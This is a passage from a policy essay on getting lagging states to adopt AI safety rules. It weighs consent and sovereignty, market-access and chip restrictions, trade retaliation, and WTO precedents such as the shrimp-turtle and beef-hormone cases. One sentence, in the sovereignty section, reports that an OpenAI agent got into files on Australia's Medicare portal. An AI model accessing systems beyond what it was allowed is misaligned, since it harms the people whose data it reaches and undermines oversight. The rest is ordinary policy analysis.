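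Arizona's old rule on falls suggests a simpler method. State B's parliament could pass a law in advance so that if the body rejects one of B's rules, the benchmark's version takes effect after six months and stays in force until B adopts a rule that the body accepts. B's own courts would apply this law, so nobody would need to decide whether the treaty itself binds developers. Parliament could repeal the law, but it would have to do so publicly, and repeal would break the treaty if the treaty required such a law.

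The clause would be most useful against delay and deadlock. B's government could pass it in a year when voters were worried about an accident, and developers couldn't then stop a later improvement just by keeping a bill stuck in committee. But a haven would refuse to pass the clause.

### Sovereignty and prior consent

President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His administration has commercial reasons to dislike outside rules, but a serious democratic argument also supports the objection. If B's voters think yearly audits cost too much, they can elect a parliament that drops them, but they can't vote out the experts who write an international benchmark or the 15 governments on the Security Council.

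Governments made the same complaint about Resolution 1540. Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned whether the Council should legislate for the world, but voted for the resolution. In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), the legal scholar Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council could make general rules but argued that they had to be necessary and proportionate to the threat.

Poorer countries have another reason for suspicion. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some developing countries asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to keep the technology from them. They were thinking of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars the other members from having them. An order from the Council would be open to much the same objection, because the two leading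 AI powers have vetoes there.

Even a modest role for the UN divides governments. In November a General Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Only 43% of the 183 states counted supported it, and the United States and the EU both objected.

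The usual reply is that a state uses its sovereignty when it agrees to be bound. The Permanent Court of International Justice took this view in 1923, after Germany refused to let a ship called the *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. Germany had promised free passage in a treaty, and the court said that the ability to make such promises was part of being sovereign. Hungary accepted the EU court's authority when it chose to join the EU, and UN members accepted the Security Council's powers when they signed the Charter.

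The *Wimbledon* case also shows a weakness of this reply. Germany made its promise in the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War had imposed on it. Consent means less when the side giving it had little choice, or when it was given long ago. Few governments that signed the Charter in 1945 could have expected the Council to tell them which laws to pass, let alone laws on software. Consent to an AI treaty could mean less after only a few years if the body kept adding requirements.

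Negotiators can deal with some of this in the treaty. Under the main convention on ship safety, for instance, most technical amendments take effect automatically unless objections come from more than a third of member governments, or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An AI treaty could let each parliament review a new requirement for six months before it became binding. Members could also have a right to leave, as Britain left the EU in 2020, but only after two years' notice, so that a haven couldn't quit on the day the body rejected its law.

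Letting each country decide alone isn't fully democratic either. Australians had no vote on the American rules for testing AI agents, yet an OpenAI agent got into files on their government's Medicare portal. If B's weak rules put people in other countries at risk, those people can reasonably claim some say in the rules. This is a good argument for asking B to accept a common minimum, but the minimum would bind B only if B agreed or the Council ordered it.

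## Whether loss of market access would move an AI laggard

A laggard that would never accept a binding order may still want to sell AI services abroad and buy foreign chips, and other governments can refuse both without its consent. Restricting this trade is the most promising way to turn a rejection into a stricter law, but it works only under several conditions. The governments that back the benchmark must control markets or supplies that the laggard needs, and be able to identify its products. They must keep the restrictions in place even when this hurts their own companies. The laggard must also stand to lose more from the restrictions than from reform, and be unable to trade elsewhere instead.

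### When a state would give in

Let V be what a laggard earns each year from its foreign AI markets, m the share of those markets in countries that ban its products, and p the probability that a ban actually stops a sale. C is the yearly cost of raising its standards. It includes inspectors, compliance and any developers who leave, minus the harm that the state's own residents avoid. The state gains by reforming if:

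V × m × p > C

So the share of its foreign markets that enforces the ban must exceed C ÷ (V × p). The table gives this threshold for State B and for State X, a large AI power. All the figures are invented.

| | State B, a small exporter | State X, a large AI power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income from foreign AI markets (V) | €400 million | €100 billion |
| Yearly cost of raising standards (C) | €120 million | €60 billion |
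| Probability that a ban stops a sale (p) | 75% | 75% |
| Share of foreign markets that must enforce | 40% | 80% |

B would reform once countries that buy just over 40% of its AI exports enforced the ban, and a single large customer might be enough. X would reform only once the ban covered 80% of its foreign markets, because €200 billion of its AI industry's €300 billion annual revenue comes from customers at home, whom a foreign ban would not affect. If X earned the whole €300 billion abroad, it would reform at 27%.

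If weak enforcement lowers p to 50%, B's threshold rises to 60% and X's to 120%. X would then keep its rules even if every other country joined the ban.

A government might also refuse on principle to give in, or because it thinks leading in AI matters more than export income. The formula can only represent these motives as a higher C, which could be very high for the United States or China.

### Who controls the models and the chips

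The EU's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, counted 59 advanced AI models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, counting Britain, in a report published on 30 November 2026, according to Realtid's *Macron ryter ifrån mot företagsledare*. A coalition without the United States and China would have plenty of customers but very few frontier models. If it banned American models, its companies would have to use weaker models or Chinese ones.

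Governments' behaviour in June 2026 suggests that they would find it hard to ban American AI models over weak American safety rules, because they want more access to those models. After the United States stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, President Macron forcefully urged it not to keep the best AI to itself, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

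Macron also warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, and he promised more money for France's own AI industry. So a supplier that uses access to its AI as leverage can lose some of that leverage.

A small group of countries has more power through its control of chips than through its customers. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. For a chip ban, m is the share of supply that members control, so these five countries alone could bring it close to 100%. France still depends on these countries. On 3 December 2026, Macron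 said it was very hard to make progress without the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the American designer Nvidia, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026).

Belfield adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations soon make the old ones uncompetitive. Smuggling is a risk, but the seller could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 2,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims would take at least 20 milliseconds longer to answer.

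The United States is one of the five suppliers, however, and it counts as a laggard if the benchmark requires binding national duties. It wouldn't cut off its own developers. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese developers have kept building frontier models, supported by a large home market and a growing chip industry. Those controls aren't a fair test of conditional access, because China couldn't end them by passing a safety law. Belfield's agreement would at least give it that option.

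### Tracing AI across borders

Governments can still restrict large companies that sell AI services, even though the services are delivered over the internet, because these companies need paying customers, bank accounts and places in app stores. The companies can also screen their business customers. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred firms that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the firms themselves are based.

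Goods made with the help of AI are much harder to trace. If an engineer in State D uses a model from B to design a pump and exports the pump to A, nothing about the pump reveals which model she used. Trager and colleagues mention existing techniques for marking digital files, as well as chain-of-custody audits, which follow an item through every company that handles it. The Forest Stewardship Council uses such audits to certify wood. But sellers of certified wood want the label because the wood can sell for more with it, while a firm that uses a banned model would want to hide it.

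Suppose members apply their ban 80% of the time but recognise only 60% of the products it covers. Then p is 48% (80% × 60%), B's threshold rises from 40% to 62.5%, and X never gives in. A ban on services that known developers sell directly would probably work better than a ban on everything made with AI, because members could recognise those services more easily.

### Models that anyone can download

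Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, and Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service within ten days of the model's release. An Italian company could therefore get R1 from Microsoft without sending data to DeepSeek.

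Italy was concerned about privacy and wasn't trying to change Chinese law. A government that wanted to keep out uncertified models could forbid cloud companies from hosting them. This would stop a lot of business use, because few firms own enough chips to run the largest models. It wouldn't stop people from running smaller ones on their own computers.

Open weights also reduce what the laggard can lose. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing directly from most foreign users, so V can be small even if the model has millions of them. If the laggard then passes a strict law, copies that people have already downloaded will still work, so any pressure has to succeed before the dangerous model is released.

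### Whether governments would keep up the pressure

The United States briefly had a rule that resembled conditional access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and offered to double the limit for governments that signed agreements with Washington on export controls and technology security. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. An AI body that relied on American chip controls could lose them after an election or in a trade deal.

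Members would also have to worry about retaliation. Canada planned to start collecting a tax on large digital companies, many of them American, on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada said it would withdraw it. Pressure over market access changed a national law within days, but it did so by removing a law that a foreign power disliked. The United States could apply this pressure alone because it buys about three quarters of Canada's goods exports.

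In August 2025 Trump threatened to put tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations, and to restrict their access to American chips. In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). Members of Congress urged him to investigate the EU's digital laws under Section 301, which lets the US government respond to foreign trade practices it considers unfair (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). After the EU fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, Trump announced an investigation (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*) and said he was considering a tariff.

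The EU had fined Google despite the earlier threats, so a large market can defy the United States more than Canada could. But the United States can still retaliate. Although the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, on 25 November his trade officials proposed new ones under Section 301, including up to 15% on EU goods, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The proposed tariffs concern excess manufacturing capacity, but the government could use the same law to retaliate against a ban on American AI.

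Suppose State A buys €2 billion of AI services a year from X, the laggard, and sells X €50 billion of other goods. If A banned X's AI services and X responded with tariffs that cut A's exports to X by 10%, A's exporters would lose €5 billion in sales, more than the €2 billion A spends on X's AI. Carmakers and farmers would lobby A's government to drop a ban that had nothing to do with their products.

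### Macron's condition for market access

Macron said at Bridgetown that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access, allAfrica reported. No leader of a large economy has come closer to endorsing the refusal of market access as a way to bring about reform. But both governments and companies have signed the Paris Call, so it matters which of them would have to agree.

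If the condition applied to companies, Google could sign and keep selling in Europe while American law stayed the same. The EU's AI Act already makes companies follow its rules if they want to sell there. If the condition applied to states, X might sign a set of general principles and do little about them. The Élysée's text includes some useful aims, such as rapid progress on incident reporting and rigorous standards for evaluating models, but a government could endorse all of them without hiring an inspector. Because signing would require so little, a small threat would be enough to get a signature. To raise standards, members would have to demand laws and enforcement, as the IAIO would.

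The signatories don't seem ready to restrict a laggard's market access. The Élysée's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. France couldn't ban imports from another country on its own anyway, because the EU sets trade policy for its members.

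The possible coalition is still fairly large. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models by the time of the summit. If the whole EU joined them in enforcing a ban, they could probably reach B's 40%, but they would struggle to reach X's 80% while the other leading power stayed out.

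### Requiring members to enforce the ban

Trager and colleagues argue that the strong version of the IAIO plan reverses the usual collective-action problem. Members that don't restrict trade would lose their own certificates, so governments would have to cooperate to avoid punishing a state rather than to punish it.

The argument is good where members trade more with each other than with the laggard. If State D saves €50 million a year by buying cheap services from B but earns €1 billion in the other members' markets, it will enforce the ban, largely regardless of whether its government cares about AI safety.

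A large laggard is different because one member's departure can give the others reason to leave. In a hypothetical club of five members, each sells €12 billion of goods a year to each of the other four, or €48 billion in total. Each also sells €40 billion to X and expects to lose all of those sales if it enforces the ban. While all five belong, each keeps €48 billion by staying and would keep only €40 billion by leaving, so they stay. If an election leads one member to leave, the remaining four each keep only €36 billion by staying, so all four do better by leaving.

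Trager and colleagues warn about this kind of collapse. By the same numbers, it is also hard to start, since no country would want to be among the first four members. Governments could solve this by signing early and agreeing that the restrictions begin only when enough of them have joined.

### What worked in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that had not joined. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group, from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members. They later banned imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.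 By 2009 every UN member had joined.

The trade limits probably helped, particularly with countries that might otherwise have become havens for CFC factories. South Korea, which exported many electrical goods, joined in 1992. But members also set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay to replace the chemicals, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Many developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Companies were also finding substitutes, which lowered C for everyone.

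The United States, one of the largest producers of CFCs, wanted the Montreal Protocol. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the US government estimated the benefits to Americans would far exceed the costs even if no other country acted. In the model of regulatory competition, the US share of the harm (sH) was already larger than its gain from loose rules (G), so nobody had to threaten the most important producer. But the American government sees stricter international rules for frontier AI as a burden, so a coalition would have to start without the United States, whose support gave the Montreal Protocol much of its strength.

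The treaty's members also considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. The IAIO's ban on goods developed with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty, with even less physical evidence to test.

The treaty's members could let a non-member keep trading if they found that it fully complied with the limits. This provision would be worth copying, because an AI body could then certify a state that had good laws but refused to join for political reasons.

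### Climate clubs and the size of the penalty

The economist William Nordhaus simulated a similar idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He divided the world into 15 regions, each of which could join a club with a minimum price for carbon emissions. Members put a tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%.

Without a tariff, the only stable clubs were those that did very little to cut emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 5% was enough to bring in almost every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff left the club well short of full membership, because cutting emissions cost the regions more at the higher price.

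An AI club would also need larger penalties to enforce more expensive standards. The threat of a small penalty might persuade most states to require incident reports within 15 days, because reporting is cheap. Independent testing before every release costs more, so it would need a larger one. If members tried to make states slow frontier development, trade restrictions would probably not be enough.

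Two of Nordhaus's assumptions are less realistic for AI. He assumes that regions outside the club don't retaliate, but the United States has repeatedly threatened to. He also assumes that members punish outsiders with a tariff. A small tariff can benefit the country that charges it, because it raises money and may push foreign sellers to lower their prices, so members are more willing to impose it. A ban on the best AI models raises no money and takes a useful tool away from the members' own companies.

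His tariff avoids the tracing problem because it covers all of an outsider's goods, whether or not they involve carbon. A tariff on all of B's exports would be just as easy to apply, but it would hurt farmers and clothing workers who have no influence over AI laboratories, and B could challenge it under trade law.

### Which laggards would change course

The threat of losing market access is best aimed at a small or medium-sized state that could regulate AI but would prefer not to. If the state exports AI services, losing access would reduce its sales, while inspectors and audits would add fairly little cost. Its government may even welcome a threat that helps it win a vote at home. State B, with its threshold of 40%, is this kind of laggard.

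A haven has more reason to resist, because strict rules would take away its main attraction. Suppose it earns €500 million a year from foreign developers and would lose €400 million of that by enforcing the benchmark. With p at 75%, import bans wouldn't persuade it to reform even if every other country joined, because it would expect to lose only €375 million. A chip ban might. If members controlled 95% of the supply and their ban worked 90% of the time, the haven would expect to lose about €428 million a year once its existing chips were out of date, slightly more than it would lose by reforming. Belfield expects chip-producing countries to oppose such havens anyway, because they would undercut the producers' own rules and companies.

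A state that lacks regulatory capacity may have no AI exports to lose and no data centres that need thousands of new chips, in which case V, the value of the trade it would lose, is close to zero. Even if it does have something to lose, the threat of a ban won't provide the trained inspectors it needs. Money and experts would lower C, the cost of raising its standards, and might lead it to change its law without any ban.

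The United States and China are the least likely to give in, because they have large home markets and can retaliate against countries that restrict them. Pressure from customers might still change what their companies do, as the EU's rules already try to do, but it would be much less likely to change national law.

These two states share one interest that doesn't depend on trade. Trager and colleagues suggest that the permanent members of the Security Council all want to stop smaller groups from using AI, including open models, to threaten them. If an accident made that danger more obvious, both states might see a benefit in stricter rules at home, which would lower C without any foreign ban.

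### Rival blocs, protectionism and poorer states

Shutting laggards out of a market could push them towards each other. If B can replace 25% of its lost sales by selling to countries outside the coalition, its threshold rises from 40% to about 53%. It might then adopt those countries' standards permanently. The danger is greatest if the United States and China each lead a club with its own certificate and require members to reject the other's. Kazakhstan, which has signed both the Call for Control and the agreement for the Shanghai organisation, would have to choose between them. Developers in rival blocs would also be less likely to warn each other about a dangerous flaw.

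This is a strong argument against starting with a total ban on a leading power. It is weaker against a narrow restriction on a haven that neither power protects, especially if any state can earn the certificate and regain access. For chips, members could also adopt the "no undercut" rule used in some export control regimes, which stops a buyer refused by one member from turning to another. But China could supply that buyer instead unless it saw some benefit in cooperating.

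Restrictions can also serve protectionism, because A's own developers profit when A shuts out a foreign rival. American officials would have some reason to suspect this of Macron's proposal. Alliancy reported that, ten days after his message to Bridgetown, he told a Paris conference that Europeans should use European platforms if they didn't want to be mere consumers of American or Chinese AI. A politician can sincerely want both safer AI and more European AI, but the importing country shouldn't be the only judge of whether a foreign law is good enough. Safety is harder to use as an excuse for protectionism if an international body makes that judgement and A's own developers have to meet the same benchmark.

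Poorer countries could suffer most, as some did when banks cut them off after FATF listed them. A ban on selling them AI products might take a translation service away from a hospital in a country that has never had a frontier developer. Restrictions on the most advanced chips would do far less damage, because these make up less than one in 400,000 chips, according to an estimate Belfield cites. The body could also leave a country alone until it hosts a frontier developer or a data centre above a certain size. After that, the country might get several years to comply and money to hire inspectors, as developing countries did under the Montreal Protocol. But a large new data centre shouldn't run for years before its first inspection, so the IAIO's own staff could inspect it until the country's regulator was ready.

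## What trade law permits, and the risk to stricter rules

Most countries that might ban uncertified AI belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as do most countries whose products they might ban. The WTO's 166 members have agreed not to block trade at will, so a ban on State B's AI would need a legal justification. State B could also use WTO rules to challenge another country's AI standards if they were stricter than the benchmark.

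### Goods, services and standards

WTO law limits discrimination in two ways. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a government that gives one country's products an advantage must give the same advantage to similar products from every other member. Under national treatment, a government must treat imports no worse than similar domestic products. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, also forbids most import and export bans.

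The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is looser. Its most-favoured-nation rule covers most services, but a government must give foreign suppliers market access and national treatment only in the sectors it has listed.

Both agreements have exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health. They also let a government take action "it considers necessary" for its essential security. In 2019, a WTO panel decided in a case between Ukraine and Russia that a government can't use this security exception just by invoking it. The exception applies only in certain circumstances, such as during a war or similar emergency, or when the goods are meant for a military. A weak AI law in a friendly country would probably not be enough. A separate exception would cover a ban ordered by the UN Security Council.

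The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers technical rules for goods. Governments must base these rules on relevant international standards unless the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve the governments' aims. If a safety rule follows such a standard, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can try to prove otherwise.

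It is not clear which of these agreements covers an AI model delivered online.

| What crosses the border | Agreement most likely to apply | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A robot with a model inside | GATT and TBT | Whether the importer may judge it by where the model was trained |
| Paid access to a model over the internet | GATS | Which listed sector, if any, includes it |
| Downloaded model weights | GATS or GATT | Whether they are a good or a service |
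| A pump designed with a model's help | GATT | Whether it differs legally from an identical pump designed without one |
| Chips sold to AI developers | GATT | Whether the security exception covers the export ban |

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* notes that the applicable trade rules depend on whether AI is classified as a good or a service, and treats that question as unresolved. 고 (2026) adds in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the TBT Agreement assumes fixed, physical products, while AI systems keep changing. Soprana (2024) argues that the EU's bans on certain AI systems, such as those used for social scoring, may conflict with its trade commitments.

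Since 1998, WTO members had also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but that agreement lapsed in March 2026. McLoone (2026) reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* that a two-day meeting in October ended without a decision on reviving it. A coalition might therefore be able to tax AI services from uncertified states instead of banning them, although it would still have to justify treating those states differently.

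### The IAIO's legal case

Trager and colleagues conclude in an appendix to their proposal that trade controls based on IAIO certificates would, at first sight, be lawful. They assume that trade law applies to AI, though they concede that this is debatable. They rely on the exceptions for life, health and security, and suggest that the IAIO could write the international standards that the TBT Agreement favours.

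Trager and colleagues expect that the controls may have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges would consider how important the protected interest is, how much the controls contribute to protecting it, how far they restrict trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the dangers of AI would weigh heavily in favour of the controls, but that how much the controls contribute and which alternatives are available would depend on how governments designed the controls.

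They are probably right about the importance of the interest. B's lawyers would have a stronger argument about alternatives, since State A could test B's models in its own laboratory instead of banning them. A could reply that its laboratory can't detect an accident that happens in B before a model is released. This is a good answer if B fails the benchmark because of its rules on internal testing, but a poor one if the problem is its labelling rules.

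The plan to start with a small group of like-minded states could also weaken the legal case. In 2012, WTO judges ruled in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels that an organisation can't produce an international standard under the TBT Agreement unless it is open to all WTO members. The organisation in that case admitted new countries only by invitation. An IAIO that did the same could still certify states, but its benchmark wouldn't have the special status the appendix relies on.

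### Shrimp and turtles

The closest precedent for an IAIO ban is a US ban on some shrimp imports. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets unless the nets have turtle excluder devices, grids that guide them out through an opening. Under a 1989 law, the United States barred shrimp from countries without an approved programme to protect turtles, and in May 1996 it began applying the ban worldwide. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. According to *US Shrimp*, the United States did not explicitly dispute that the ban broke the GATT's rule against import bans, and relied entirely on the agreement's exceptions.

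The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled in 1998 that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but that the United States had pursued it unfairly:

- It approved only countries whose programmes were essentially the same as its own.
- It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, but made no serious effort to do so with the four complainants.
- It gave the Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt and the others four months.
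- It gave rejected countries no formal hearing or written reasons.
- It refused shrimp caught with the approved devices if the country where they were caught had no certificate.

The United States kept the law but changed how it applied it. From July 1999, a country could qualify without the devices if its programme was comparably effective. American officials had to explain a preliminary refusal and suggest what the country could do to pass. Shrimp caught with the devices could also enter from uncertified countries. Meanwhile, American diplomats joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

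Malaysia challenged the new version too. It argued that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before banning anything, and could not make access to its market depend on standards it had set alone. In October 2001 the WTO Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It reasoned that requiring a finished agreement would give every country in the talks a veto, so serious, good-faith efforts to reach one were enough, provided they continued. It also found that because the United States required a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, Malaysia was free to choose one that suited its conditions.

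The case shows that a country can lawfully keep a ban of this kind, but not that the ban changed Malaysian law, because Malaysia had not applied for a certificate.

### What this means for an AI ban

A ban would be much safer if it depended on whether a state meets the benchmark's purpose rather than its exact words. State E, whose regulator receives developers' safety logs every night, should get a certificate even though its law has no 72-hour deadline. The body should also give every state reasons for a refusal, a chance to respond and reasonable time to adapt.

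A careful developer in a badly regulated country poses a harder problem. Because the IAIO would certify jurisdictions, A would ban this developer's models along with all others from B. That closely resembles refusing shrimp caught with the right nets. A could admit developers that passed an independent audit, but B's government would feel less pressure. If the developers behind half of B's €400 million in AI exports got in this way, the share of foreign markets needed to enforce the ban before B reformed would rise from 40% to 80%.

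A might defend a ban on the whole country by arguing that nobody can trust a developer's safety record unless a competent regulator checks it. This argument is stronger for AI than for shrimp, because an inspector can check a shrimp net just by looking at it.

Trade law would also make it hard to exempt a powerful country. Under the basic version of the IAIO plan, members could ban B's AI and keep buying American AI, even if both countries failed the benchmark for the same reason. B would have an obvious discrimination claim. The United States lost part of a case for a similar reason in 2005. It defended its ban on foreign online betting as protecting public morals, but couldn't show that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

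The shrimp case is an imperfect guide because the United States relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, under which a measure only has to relate to its aim. An AI ban that relied on the exception for life and health would have to be necessary, which is harder to prove. A panel set up in September 2026 may produce a newer ruling on the EU's carbon border charge, which depends on emissions from producing goods abroad. Russia brought the case and 18 other members reserved the right to take part, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026).

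Governments already object to restrictions based on political trust. In June, China told the WTO's services council that an EU cybersecurity proposal would let officials exclude whole countries' suppliers because of "non-technical risks", according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). A published benchmark with evidence for every answer would be easier to defend.

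### When the stricter state has to explain itself

The beef hormones dispute concerned rules that were stricter than the international standard. From 1989 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned imports of beef from cattle given growth hormones. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that allowed five of the hormones. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

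The WTO's food safety agreement lets a government choose more protection than an international standard provides, but the government must base its stricter rule on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body confirmed in 1998, in a case about meat from cattle treated with hormones, that governments have a right to choose more protection. The Europeans still lost because their studies covered the general dangers of the hormones, not the specific risk from residues in the meat. If they had adopted the international Codex standards, WTO judges would have presumed that their rules were lawful.

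The Europeans kept the ban, so from 1999 the United States charged 100% tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, including Roquefort cheese. The two sides compromised ten years later, when the Europeans agreed to let in more untreated beef duty-free.

The food safety agreement doesn't cover AI, and the TBT Agreement is gentler on strict governments. In a 2002 case about which fish may be sold as sardines, the Appellate Body decided that the complaining country must prove that the international standard is effective and appropriate for the other side's aims. (Peru proved it and won.)

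Suppose B challenges A's 24-hour deadline for incident reports because the benchmark allows 72 hours. B would have to show that 72 hours is enough for what A wants to achieve. If A's records show that in six of 20 incidents the same fault caused harm elsewhere between the 24th and 72nd hours, B will probably lose. If A picked 24 hours because it sounded strict, A could lose. Governments with stricter rules should therefore collect this evidence early, especially for rules meant to prevent disasters that have not happened yet.

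### How a floor becomes a ceiling

A benchmark meant as a minimum that states may exceed can become a maximum without anybody changing its text. This can happen through a trade challenge, but governments can also question each other's rules in WTO committees without suing. The committee on technical barriers discussed 79 trade concerns at its November meeting, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

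India faced this sort of pressure in a recent peer review of its trade policy. The EU complained that Indian quality-control orders relied on domestic standards that departed from international ones, and the United States welcomed the repeal of some of the orders, according to Business Standard's *US, EU strongly criticise India's tariffs, non-tariff trade barriers*. India replied that the rules protected health, safety and the environment. The review may not have caused the repeals, since an Indian government committee had also recommended changes. But an AI body that reviewed national laws would give exporters a similar chance to complain about rules they considered too strict.

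Mutual recognition can have the same effect. Suppose A agrees to admit any model that a certified regulator has approved. After reforms, B audits its developers once a year, as the benchmark requires, while A audits its own every six months. A's developers pay for an extra audit each year that their foreign competitors avoid, so they ask parliament to drop it, even though nobody has ordered A to lower its standard.

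A government might also give up a strict rule in exchange for lower tariffs or a powerful state's signature on the treaty. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have made a similar bargain within the United States by barring individual states from imposing duties stricter than the federal ones.

Treaty wording can help prevent this. The constitution of the International Labour Organization says that its labour treaties don't affect national laws that treat workers better. The EU's founding treaty likewise lets members keep or introduce stricter environmental rules than the EU has agreed. An AI treaty could say:

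*This benchmark is a minimum. A party may adopt or keep stricter rules, and may apply them to imported AI on the same terms as its own. A certificate shows that a jurisdiction meets the minimum and does not entitle its products to enter another party's market.*

A promise to "harmonise national rules with the benchmark" or to admit certified products "without further requirements" would be dangerous. The body should have no authority to mark a state down for exceeding the benchmark. Trager and colleagues say their plan is compatible with groups of countries adding requirements beyond the global standard, but the treaty would need to say so.

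This clause would not bind a WTO member that stayed out of the AI treaty. WTO members could solve this with a waiver, like the one they granted in 2003 to governments that trade rough diamonds only within a certification scheme meant to keep out "conflict diamonds". A waiver could protect both the ban on uncertified AI and the stricter rules. It legally needs approval from three quarters of the members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so the United States could block it.

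### Does the benchmark sink to the lowest level?

Suppose five states are negotiating a deadline for incident reports. The shortest deadlines they would accept are 24 hours, 48 hours, 72 hours, 7 days and 15 days, and each would also accept a longer one. If all five must agree, the benchmark will be 15 days, and B, which already allows 15 days, would meet it without changing anything. If three votes are enough, the group could agree on 72 hours.

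Consensus can work badly at the WTO. At the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Brazil and Turkey blocked a longer extension of the agreement on digital duties, and the members couldn't agree on a plan for discussing reform. Sixty-six countries, including China and the EU members, decided to apply their own agreement on digital trade among themselves, according to Spisak (2026), in *WTO reform after Yaoundé*.

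Voting keeps standards from being set at the lowest level, but the governments that lose may not accept the result. The Codex standards on hormones passed by four votes, and the United States then used them against governments that had opposed them.

Vogel's evidence in *Trading Up* suggests that a low benchmark need not keep standards low. When the US Congress set national limits on car pollution, it let California keep stricter ones. Carmakers had to meet California's limits to sell in its large market, and in 1990 Congress brought the national limits closer to them. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the United States also supported stricter limits in Europe, which would give them an advantage over competitors that didn't build such cars.

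Consensus limits what governments will sign, but a large market can change what companies do and what their governments later accept. A weak first benchmark is therefore tolerable if large markets may set stricter rules. If the benchmark becomes a ceiling, they can no longer use those rules to help raise it. Permission to set stricter rules can also be withdrawn, as happened to California in June 2025, when President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of the waivers that allowed its stricter vehicle rules.

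Vogel's mechanism works only for rules about selling, not for rules about what happens inside a laboratory. For internal testing, how strict a standard governments agree on matters more.

### Trade rules without a final court

The WTO's Appellate Body, which decided the shrimp and hormones cases, has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. The United States accuses it of inventing rights and obligations that members never agreed to. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

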